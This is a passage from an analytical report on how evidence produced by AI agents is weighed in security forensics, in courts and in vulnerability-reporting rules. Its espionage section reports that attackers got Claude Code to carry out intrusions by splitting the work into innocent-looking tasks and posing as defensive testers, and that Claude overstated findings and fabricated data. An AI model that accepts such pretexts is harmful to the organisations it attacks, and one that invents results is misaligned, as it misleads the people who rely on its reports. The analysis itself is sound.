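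The report that comes out of all this should keep what the agent observed apart from what it inferred. For the export, a usable version might be:

- Observed: the server log and the firewall log both record a 2 GB transfer from the customer table at 23:14, under the account "maria".
- Inferred: someone other than Maria used the account, because it logged in from a country where she has never worked.
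- Alternatives not ruled out: Maria was travelling, or used a service that hides her location.
- Not examined: Maria's laptop, and any log entries older than 30 days.

A reader can dispute the second line without having to doubt the first.

### Professional guidance on AI

Forensic specialists mostly accept AI as a way to find leads and are wary of letting it decide anything. Lyle and colleagues advise examiners to confirm what an AI tool reports, because the results depend on training data that may not suit the case. Forensic Focus' *AI In Digital Forensics* recommends starting with familiar cases and verifying every AI finding independently with approved forensic methods.

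At a workshop for practitioners, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) said AI may be useful for finding leads, sorting documents and emails, and helping with programming. They said it should not drive decisions such as whether an image or video depicts a child. Investigators may still find an overlooked email another way, but a wrong judgment about such an image could send someone to prison or leave a victim unprotected.

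In February 2026, the Academy of Experts published guidance for expert witnesses on using AI in their work. Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* (2026) lists invented facts, bias and the difficulty of validation among the risks.

Examiners now also investigate AI systems. *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems* (2026), a journal editorial, calls for research into the traces that AI programs leave on a user's device and into how providers hand over their records. When an attacker works through a hosted agent, much of the best evidence may be in the provider's logs, which neither the victim nor the police can access without the provider's help.

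### Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an investigation that depended on such logs. It accuses a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

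The attackers split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude scanned the targets' networks, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise (IoCs), traces such as server addresses, domain names and file hashes that others can search for in their own logs. Anthropic's 13-page report contains none and does not explain why Anthropic blamed China. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that Anthropic named none of the open-source hacking tools it mentioned. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims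 of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes the security expert Kevin Beaumont, who complained of a "complete lack of IoCs" and thought existing defences would probably detect such tools.

Beaumont's second point weakens the case for using indicators in defence, but they would still have been useful as evidence. A security company that found one of the addresses in a client's logs from September could have confirmed part of the story. Indicators would not have confirmed the 80 to 90% figure, however, because a victim's logs show what commands arrived but usually not whether a person or a model chose them. Outside researchers also questioned that figure, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

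Anthropic put the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort" without defining effort. To evaluate that figure, readers would have needed a definition and some counts from Anthropic's own records. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, but it would be much higher if measured by the importance of the decisions, since people decided whom to attack and what to steal.

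Anthropic originally wrote in its online summary that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A table of requests per minute would have let readers catch the error.

The attackers also had trouble with evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it told them, much as maintainers do with AI-written bug reports.

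Claude wrote detailed notes on the attacks as it went, but a note that it had broken into a database shows only that it wrote the note. Anthropic states that it validated the successful intrusions, which suggests that it did more than read the notes, but it doesn't describe its validation method. It also used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data from the investigation and doesn't explain how its staff checked that analysis. A forensic laboratory would have to document both how it validated the intrusions and how it checked the analysis.

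Anthropic later filled some of the gaps. On 17 December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, testified at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI companies. Some specialists may therefore have been able to check the indicators, but the public could not.

Graham also gave three grounds for blaming China. The attackers reached Claude through a sophisticated network built to hide their origin, and technical evidence from that network pointed to a Chinese group. Their targets matched known Chinese interests. They kept Chinese working hours, with lunch breaks, and stopped for Chinese national holidays. The holidays are stronger evidence than the hours, which several countries share, but a careful impostor could imitate both. The network is potentially the best evidence,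 but the testimony includes no details of it that outsiders could test.

Guru, Moix and Klein added in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) that the group had run Claude Code on Kali Linux, a widely used system for security testing. They counted 30 attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, and noted that dozens of less dangerous attackers had used about as many. They thought this group differed in how it had linked the steps so that the agent could carry out most of an attack. All three work for Anthropic, so this added detail comes from the same source.

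MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry for the attack, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but the techniques it lists cite Anthropic's report, so the two would count as one source on Casey's scale. The entry also goes slightly further than the report in one place, listing the attackers' servers under a heading for machines taken over from someone else. Anthropic wrote only that the attackers used "dedicated penetration testing systems".

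Anthropic's next major account of such attacks, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), was easier to check. It lists indicators for a Russian espionage operation and names the malicious programs involved. It also refers readers to a Microsoft report from July on the same method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi. Other investigators can compare the two accounts and search their own records for the programs, but the details of how the attackers used Claude still come only from Anthropic.

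## When can a machine's finding be used in court?

In a US federal trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see a piece of evidence, and the jury decides how much to believe it. The judge's two most important tests for computer output are authenticity and reliability. An item is authentic if it is what the party offering it claims it is. Judges test reliability when a party offers an expert opinion, by asking whether the expert used a sound method and applied it properly. An agent's report can easily be authentic but unreliable. If a company shows that a document is the report its agent wrote on 4 March, the document is authentic even if everything in it is wrong.

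Proving that an item is authentic takes much less evidence than getting an expert's opinion admitted. For authenticity, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine, while for an expert's opinion, the party must persuade the judge that the opinion is more likely than not reliable.

### Showing that a record is genuine

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists ways to authenticate an item. Rule 901(b)(9), the one written for machines, calls for evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. For example, an engineer might explain how a server writes its log and how the company keeps the server's clock correct.

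Since December 2017, parties have often been able to authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of an engineer's testimony. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a record that an electronic system generated. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device, usually by matching hashes, as in forensic work. The party offering the evidence must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material.

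Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the machine produces accurate results, which makes reliability part of the test for authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines 19 federal court opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 that discuss the rule. In one, a Mississippi court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that recorded them. But a witness who knows the item can also authenticate it, without showing that the machine is accurate. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mention that route, and the parties offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the cases. Whether anyone examines a machine's accuracy at this stage may therefore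 depend on which route a party chooses.

The low standard for authenticity is a problem when evidence is easy to forge. One of curl's reporters invented a debugger session in 2025, and a server log could be invented the same way. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a working draft of a rule on AI forgeries, Rule 901(c). A party alleging a forgery would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not genuine. The draft covers text as well as video, so it would apply to a log forged with AI.

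The committee has not proposed the draft for adoption, partly because few judges have encountered alleged deepfakes. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a survey in which 15 of 931 federal judges had, though that count excludes forgeries that nobody noticed.

### Testing an expert's opinion

Rule 702 requires an expert witness to have relevant knowledge that will help the jury, rely on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case.

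In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions a judge can ask about a scientific method:

- Can someone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, for example before publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and are there standards for using it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

A method does not have to score well on every question. In 1999, the Court extended the judge's duty to technical and other experts, including security consultants.

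A consultant who relies on an agent must therefore defend that reliance. The hardest part will often be establishing the agent's error rate. Neither Anthropic's 94.2% nor curl's 11.1% measures how often an agent correctly identifies the cause of a break-in. The consultant would need test results for that task from the same version of the agent, preferably on similar networks.

### When no expert testifies

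Rule 702 regulates witnesses, so a party could try to avoid it by offering a program's conclusion without an expert, either with a Rule 902(13) certificate or through an employee who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that testimony.

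The rule against hearsay probably doesn't keep out unreliable machine output. It generally bars out-of-court statements offered as true, largely because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. A program can't be cross-examined, and the committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to a program's output. The official note to Rule 902(13) lets a party object that certified output is unreliable, but it doesn't set out a test for deciding the objection.

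At the committee's meeting in May 2026, two invited speakers discussed the phone-extraction tool Cellebrite. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that an exact copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but that if someone then feeds the contents to an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, the output is an opinion and should get more scrutiny. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, agreed and added that a judge can currently admit Cellebrite's analytical conclusions through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 review.

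### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by drafting a new rule, which it approved for publication in May 2025 by eight votes to one, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft was released for public comment on 15 August 2025. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

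The comment period closed on 16 February 2026, with 59 written comments received. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many critics considered "machine-generated" too broad and the exemption too vague. Others thought the rule would let parties use AI evidence without an expert.

The committee rewrote the draft in response. The May 2026 version has five parts:

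1. If evidence is a product of artificial intelligence, comes without an expert witness and would fall under Rule 702 if a person testified to it, the party offering it must show that it will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, is the product of reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.
2. The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof.
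3. The other side must get reasonable notice.
4. The rule does not apply to facts a court may accept without proof. Courts already treat distances from Google Maps this way.
5. Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

The second part was a compromise. One alternative would always have required an expert to establish reliability, and another would also have required an expert at trial. The committee preferred a version that would let convincing validation tests replace the expert. That might work for a narrow tool that many laboratories have tested, but it would rarely work for a general-purpose agent whose model changes every few months.

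A draft note suggests that judges consider whether testers have validated the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of its developer have evaluated it, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to it. Judges should also look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. Looking at these would partly meet Williams's (2026) criticism that the current rules don't address AI's lack of traceability and reproducibility. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, unless an expert can explain its training and point to validation studies with a low error rate.

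On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. The changes were large enough to require a new round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from specialists first. They planned an autumn mini-conference where technical experts and practising lawyers would discuss Rule 707 together with the deepfake draft. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* gives the date as 15 October. The meeting was meant partly to decide whether the rules are needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

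The outlook for both drafts is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Rule 707 can't take effect before December 2029, even if the committee revives it.

### Is the rule needed?

The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. The Justice Department similarly told the committee that judges can already require experts under their general power to manage a trial, and that courts have not yet seen parties offer AI evidence without one. One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing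 Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) adds that offering such technical evidence without an expert would be a foolish risk.

Owens said the problem isn't hypothetical because federal defenders are already seeing this kind of evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also consider it a current problem, especially in criminal cases. Another weakness of the redundancy argument is that one judge may demand an expert while another accepts a certificate, and a defendant can't predict which will happen. Roth called it untenable to allow courts to admit analytical AI output without Rule 702 scrutiny.

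The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the rule was too broad because "machine-generated" would cover routine material such as GPS data, surveillance footage and electronic health records. Parties would then have to argue about reliability even when nobody doubts it. Roth prefers "computer-generated conclusions", which fits the rule's purpose better because the danger comes from a program drawing an inference that people would normally expect from an expert. For example, a program draws a conclusion when it names a person in surveillance footage, while the camera only records what happened in front of it.

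The committee answered part of this objection by switching to "artificial intelligence". The new definition is still broad, and a conventional vulnerability scanner that recommends patches might well meet it. But the rule would apply only to output that would require expert testimony if it came from a person, which probably excludes most routine records. Roth's term would put the same idea in the title and avoid a definition of AI that could soon be out of date. It would still leave borderline cases. A "suspicious login" alert, unlike a login record, is a conclusion in the ordinary sense.

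The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, feared the opposite effect. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the published text would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for using AI output without an expert also confirms that such use is possible. After the comments closed, the committee added a requirement for an expert in all but exceptional cases, which answers the concern fairly well. The draft note also states that the rule is not meant to encourage parties to replace live experts with AI.

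### Weber and Cybercheck

There are still few reported decisions on AI-generated evidence (Quinn Emanuel, *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI*, 2025). Two of the best-known examples come from state courts, and in both a witness was supposed to explain the output.

*Matter of Weber* is an October 2024 decision by a court in Saratoga County, New York. A beneficiary of a family trust accused the trustee of costing the trust money by keeping a property in the Bahamas. The beneficiary's expert had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to check a calculation of the trust's losses. He could not remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had used.

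The court itself asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would be worth at the end of January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97 on one court computer, $948,209.63 on a second, and slightly more than $951,000 on a third. The judge wrote that the differences were not large but that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. He declined to rely on the calculation, and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

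Any judge could repeat this simple experiment, but it is easy to read too much into the results. The answers differed by about 0.3%, much less than opposing experts usually do. Even three identical answers would not have shown that Copilot was right, because it could have made the same mistake each time. The more serious problem was that the expert's prompt was missing, so nobody could repeat his check and the court could test only Copilot in general. He could have avoided the dispute by downloading the fund's prices and doing the calculation in a spreadsheet that the other side could inspect.

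Cybercheck's missing records had more serious consequences, because prosecutors used its reports in murder cases. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold the tool to police forces in the US. It searched publicly available online data and was supposed to show when a person's "cyber profile" had been near a particular wireless device. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the tool was more than 90% accurate.

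Defence lawyers had trouble checking that figure. NBC News and *Wired* reported in 2024 that the company did not keep the data behind its reports. In an Akron, Ohio, murder case, the defence pointed to two reports on the same suspect that listed the same place, time of day and accuracy but different dates. A New York judge had already excluded Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or generally accepted. An Ohio judge blocked Cybercheck evidence after Mosher refused to disclose how the tool worked.

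The 90% figure means little without test cases that have known answers. In a real case, investigators could at least have compared a report with phone company records or video. The two Akron reports could not both describe the night of the killing, and without the underlying data nobody outside the company could find out where the first date had come from.

Rule 707 would probably not have governed either case, even in federal court, because Mosher and the expert in *Weber* both testified. Rule 702 would have applied. The cases therefore don't show that parties are exploiting the gap. They undermine the idea that an expert witness solves the problem, because an expert who can't reconstruct what the program did is not much more useful than an employee who ran it.

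### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone points to evidence of a fault. If someone does, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it worked.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that a computer had been operating properly before a court could admit its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or resulted from data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the courts returned to an older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

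The Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, at about the same time. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, of stealing the money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, most of them after prosecutions by the Post Office. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000.

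Horizon had bugs that could make money appear to be missing. A subpostmaster saw only a wrong balance, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and the records of known faults. Defendants therefore had to produce evidence held by their accuser or its supplier. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021 and criticised the Post Office for failing to disclose what it knew. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

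The presumption was only part of the cause, because the Post Office also failed in its duty to disclose problems with Horizon. A stricter evidence rule might have produced only a routine certificate from Fujitsu. The American system has the same weakness, since a Rule 902(13) certificate is similar to the proof that section 69 required, and its value depends on whether its signer knows about the faults.

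From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption. Deciding which records a new rule should cover is hard because prosecutors also rely on vast numbers of text messages and photographs that nobody disputes. The American committee has struggled with a similar question over Rule 707.

The presumption that a machine was working properly is harder to defend for AI agents. It suits a weighing machine, which is either in order or broken. A language model can run as its maker intended and still give the wrong cause for a break-in, so evidence that the computer was working is weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

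### A breach lawsuit

Suppose thieves steal customer records from an online pharmacy on 3 March, and the customers sue in federal court, arguing that the pharmacy carelessly left a known flaw in its file-transfer server unfixed. An investigator copied the server's disk on 5 March. In June, an AI agent working for the customers examined the copy and reported that the server was exploitable on 3 March and that the thieves used the flaw to get in at 02:10. It attached a proof of concept that reads a planted file from a restored copy of the server.

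The customers start with the disk. An examiner can certify under Rule 902(14) that the hash of the copy the agent used matches the hash recorded on 5 March. That should authenticate the copy, but it doesn't show what was on the server two days earlier. The pharmacy may argue that its staff reinstalled an old, vulnerable version on 4 March while trying to repair the damage. To answer this, the customers need the server's installation log or a backup from before the break-in, each with its own certificate or witness.

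A technician could tell the jury that the proof-of-concept script ran and returned the secret text. Explaining why this means an outsider could have read customer records takes specialised knowledge, so the customers should call an expert under Rule 702. The expert should personally rerun the test and the controls described in the section on working exploits, such as trying the script against a repaired version. It then hardly matters that an agent wrote the script, because the expert's opinion rests on an experiment that the pharmacy's expert can repeat.

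But the experiment doesn't show whether a stranger on the internet could have reached the flaw, because the expert's computer can connect freely to the restored server in the laboratory. If the pharmacy's firewall accepted connections only from the pharmacy's offices on 3 March, a stranger could not have reached it. The firewall is a separate device, so its settings are not on the copied disk. Unless the customers get its configuration history from the pharmacy, the expert has to limit the opinion to what someone inside the network could have done.

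| What the customers want to prove | Main evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The disk copy is genuine | Matching hashes and a Rule 902(14) certificate | The hash dates only from 5 March |
| The server had the flaw on 3 March | Installation log or earlier backup | Someone changed the software after the theft |
| An outsider could exploit it that day | An expert's rerun of the proof of concept, plus the firewall's history | The laboratory allows connections that the firewall blocked |
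| The thieves did exploit it | Server and network logs, interpreted by an expert | The thieves used another way in |

The agent's claim about 02:10 is much harder to get admitted because it is an opinion about a past event, and rerunning the exploit cannot confirm it. Suppose the server log shows an unusual request at 02:10 and the firewall log shows a large transfer four minutes later. Both entries fit the agent's account, but a thief with a stolen password might have left similar traces.

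If the customers offer the agent's report through the technician who started it, the current rules don't settle whether they also need an expert. One judge might require one, while another might accept a certificate and leave the pharmacy to challenge the report before the jury. Under the revised Rule 707, the customers would have to give notice and would almost certainly need an expert to show that the agent reliably identifies causes of break-ins. The judge would also ask what records the agent had kept. Any passages a consultant added would raise an ordinary hearsay problem, since a person wrote them outside court.

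The pharmacy could also use the method from *Weber* and run the agent again. If three of ten runs on the same logs identify a stolen password as the cause, the jury should hear about it. According to Rule 707's draft note, opponents will attack AI output by showing such inconsistencies, because they can't cross-examine the program.

The customers would do better to use the agent's report as a lead and not show it to the jury. Their expert can read the same log entries, look for signs that only this flaw would leave, check the password records for an ordinary login, and say which other explanations remain. The pharmacy can then cross-examine the expert on every step. If the expert can only repeat the agent's 90% confidence figure, the judge should exclude the opinion under Rule 702.

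The customers still have to address how the thieves got in, because to win damages for negligence they generally have to show that the negligence caused their loss. The proof of concept may convince a jury that the pharmacy left a vulnerability in its system, but if the thieves got in with a stolen password, that vulnerability did not cause the theft.

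## How much evidence is enough to act?

To win their case, the pharmacy's customers have to persuade a jury that their account is more likely than not to be true. An engineer at the pharmacy who suspected the same flaw before the theft should have acted on much weaker evidence, because installing a patch wastes only an hour if it turns out to be unnecessary, while skipping it can let a thief take the whole database.

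We can turn this into a rule. Suppose a finding is true with probability p. Acting on it costs C if it is false. Ignoring it costs L if it is true, where L is the loss that acting would have prevented. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of ignoring the finding is p × L. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to:

act when p > C / (C + L)

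Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so any unit will do. The costs below are invented.

| Action | C | L | Threshold | Example probability | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install an existing patch that is easy to undo | 1 | 99 | 1% | 5% | 0.95 | 4.95 |
| Cut off a busy server | 50 | 50 | 50% | 30% | 35 | 15 |
| Publicly accuse a named party | 99 | 1 | 99% | 95% | 4.95 | 0.95 |

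So it makes sense to install the patch even though the finding is probably false, and to withhold the accusation even though it is probably true. L is small for the accusation because the company can remove the intruder without naming anyone.

The three actions also depend on different claims. For the patch, p is the probability that the flaw is real and matters on this system. An accusation usually requires all three of Lin's steps, which are identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party responsible. If an investigator is 90% sure of each step, given the ones before it, the accusation has a 73% chance of being right. To reach 99% overall, the investigator would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step.

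### When to check first

Checking the finding before deciding is often the best choice. Suppose a check always gives the right answer, costs K in labour, and causes an extra loss of D if the finding is true, because the attacker has more time. Checking first then has an expected cost of K + p × D.

For the busy server, suppose K is 2 and D is 10. Checking is then the cheapest option when p is between 5% and 80%. Below 5%, checking isn't worth the labour, and above 80%, the company should cut the server off immediately. If the intruder is already copying the database, D might be 45, and checking is cheapest only when p is between 40% and about 51%. Once D reaches 46, checking is never better than both of the other options.

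Checking a finding before acting on it is rarely worthwhile if the check would take longer than making the change and undoing it. If an engineer can install a patch in ten minutes and remove it in ten more, an hour spent confirming the flaw first is mostly wasted.

Real checks are also sometimes wrong, and some can't change the decision. In the earlier example, a failed attempt to prove a flaw lowered its probability from 50% to 13%. Since 13% is still far above the 1% threshold, someone with a patch that is easy to install should install it whether or not the attempt succeeds. For the server, where the threshold is 50%, the same result would be enough to decide against acting.

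### Where the rule breaks down

The rule adds up the harms of an error as if one person bore them all. In practice, someone who sends an AI-written report loses almost nothing if it is false. If C is zero for the sender, the sender's threshold is also zero, so every candidate is worth sending from their point of view. The maintainer bears the harm of a false report, and the software's users are harmed if the maintainer ignores a real flaw. Accusations have a similar problem, because the accused bears most of the harm of an error while the accuser may get favourable publicity.

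The harm from a false finding also depends on how many others there are. One false report takes up part of an afternoon, but the fiftieth that month may delay a fix for a real flaw.

The probabilities are also poorly known. Anthropic's 94.2% and curl's 11.1% both describe findings from Anthropic's models, and neither is the probability that the next report is true. This hardly matters for a patch that takes little work, since both numbers are far above 1%, but it matters a great deal for an accusation. To be 95% confident that an agent's accusations are right at least 99% of the time, a tester would need to see about 299 correct ones in a row, in cases where the true culprit is known. The agent's own statement that it is 99% sure can't replace that testing.

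L is uncertain too, because it depends on whether anyone will attack. Two of the official tests below are mostly about that question.

### The test for a CVE record

None of the official tests gives a percentage, but the consequences of each one suggest roughly how strict it should be. In the breach from the last section, the agent's evidence was a proof of concept that worked on a restored copy of the server, plus two log entries showing an unusual request at 02:10 and a large transfer soon after. Suppose the flaw has no CVE record yet.

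Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, an organisation that assigns identifiers should do so if it has "reasonable evidence to determine the existence of a Vulnerability", the flaw is or will be public, and the product is within its remit. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it "SHOULD err on the side of assignment", so that people have a name for the problem while they debate it.

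The proof of concept would probably pass if someone had rerun it with proper controls and the access it gave broke one of the product's security rules. The log entries are unnecessary because a flaw can get a record before anyone has exploited it.

This low threshold makes sense because mistakes are fairly easy to correct. The organisation can reject a published record, with an explanation, or mark it as disputed. A rejected record stays in the catalogue so that people can see it is invalid. But everyone who uses the product may still have to work out whether a mistaken record affects them, and the organisation that assigned the identifier does none of that work.

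The maker of the product normally gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme has to decide. If the report is still private and the maker decides that there is no vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute process, as curl's reporter did.

### The US test for exploited vulnerabilities

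CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalogue, required "reliable evidence" that attackers were using a flaw. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out three criteria for listing a flaw: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. People who nominate a flaw through CISA's newer web form must supply the same three things.

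CISA treats a flaw as actively exploited only when it has "reliable evidence that execution of malicious code was performed" by someone without the system owner's permission. Failed attempts count, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy system set up to attract attackers), but scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not.

The agent's proof of concept therefore doesn't help here, however reliable it is. It shows that an attacker could use the flaw, but CISA wants evidence that one did or tried to. The 02:10 request might be enough if the log preserved its contents and they included code that attacks this flaw. That attempt would count even if the thieves actually got in with a stolen password. If the log shows only that the request was unusually long, the evidence is much weaker.

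An entry in the catalogue can set off urgent work across the US government. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive with BOD 26-04, which bases the urgency of a patch on four things: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain (CISA, 2026). Agencies may defer work on lower-risk flaws.

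These factors mostly affect L, and catalogue status partly indicates how likely an attack is. According to a law firm's analysis, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, agencies have three days to deal with flaws in the most urgent group and must also check whether an attacker has already used the flaw on that system. A patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" about more than a hundred agencies meeting them.

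### The EU's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) lists this among the Act's new obligations. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that opened the same day, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

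Under the European Union's definition, a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. The wording is close to CISA's, but the Act's preamble describes cases in which a manufacturer establishes that a breach affecting its users or other people "has resulted from" someone using the flaw. A failed attack on a honeypot would count in the US but probably not in the EU. The preamble also exempts flaws that researchers find in good faith, so an agent's discovery doesn't trigger the duty unless an attacker has also used the flaw.

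In the pharmacy example, the duty falls on the manufacturer of the file-transfer server. The stolen-password explanation now matters, because if the thieves logged in normally, the flaw did not cause the breach. The manufacturer would want a trace that only this exploit leaves, or similar traces from other customers. SAFECode, an industry body, advises manufacturers to ask whether they can distinguish malicious exploitation from testing or research. That distinction gets harder to make as more people run agents that probe software.

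Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that a vulnerability in its product is being actively exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty".

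Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting clock. If the pharmacy forwards its agent's report at 09:00 on Monday, the manufacturer has to assess it. If its staff are reasonably certain by 15:00, the early warning is due by 15:00 on Tuesday. But suppose the manufacturer's own agent had reached the same conclusion at 03:00, and nobody read it for six hours. A regulator could argue that the clock started at 03:00. The manufacturer would need good records of its own to answer, because the reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

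Each deadline requires more detail than the last. The early warning can contain little more than the fact of exploitation and the countries where the product is available. The final report covers severity and impact, but it includes information about the attacker only "where available", so the manufacturer can meet the deadline without accusing anyone. The first warning still takes some effort, because the manufacturer must also inform affected users once it is aware of the exploitation.

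A finding that does not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting can still be reported voluntarily. Anyone may report a vulnerability or a near miss to the authorities, although the response teams may deal with mandatory reports first.

| Test | Operative words | Proof of concept on a test copy | Evidence from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists | Probably enough, if the result breaks a security rule | Not needed |
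| US catalogue | "reliable evidence" of malicious code run by an actor without permission | Doesn't count as exploitation | An attempt can be enough, even on a honeypot |
| EU reporting duty | "reliable evidence" of exploitation by a malicious actor | Doesn't trigger the duty | Should link an actual breach to this flaw |

### When an agent acts on its own finding

The official tests leave time for a person to look at the evidence. An agent connected to a firewall or a deployment system can act within seconds, by blocking an address, isolating a machine or installing a patch. This speed helps most when an intruder is active, because delay then does more harm. But the agent's errors can also cause outages before anyone has read the finding.

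The 50% threshold for a busy server is hard to meet. On Axelsson's figures for a small site, even an agent that caught every intrusion would meet it only if it raised no more than about one false alarm per 50,000 harmless records. With one false alarm per 1,000, it would wrongly isolate about 50 machines for each one it was right to isolate.

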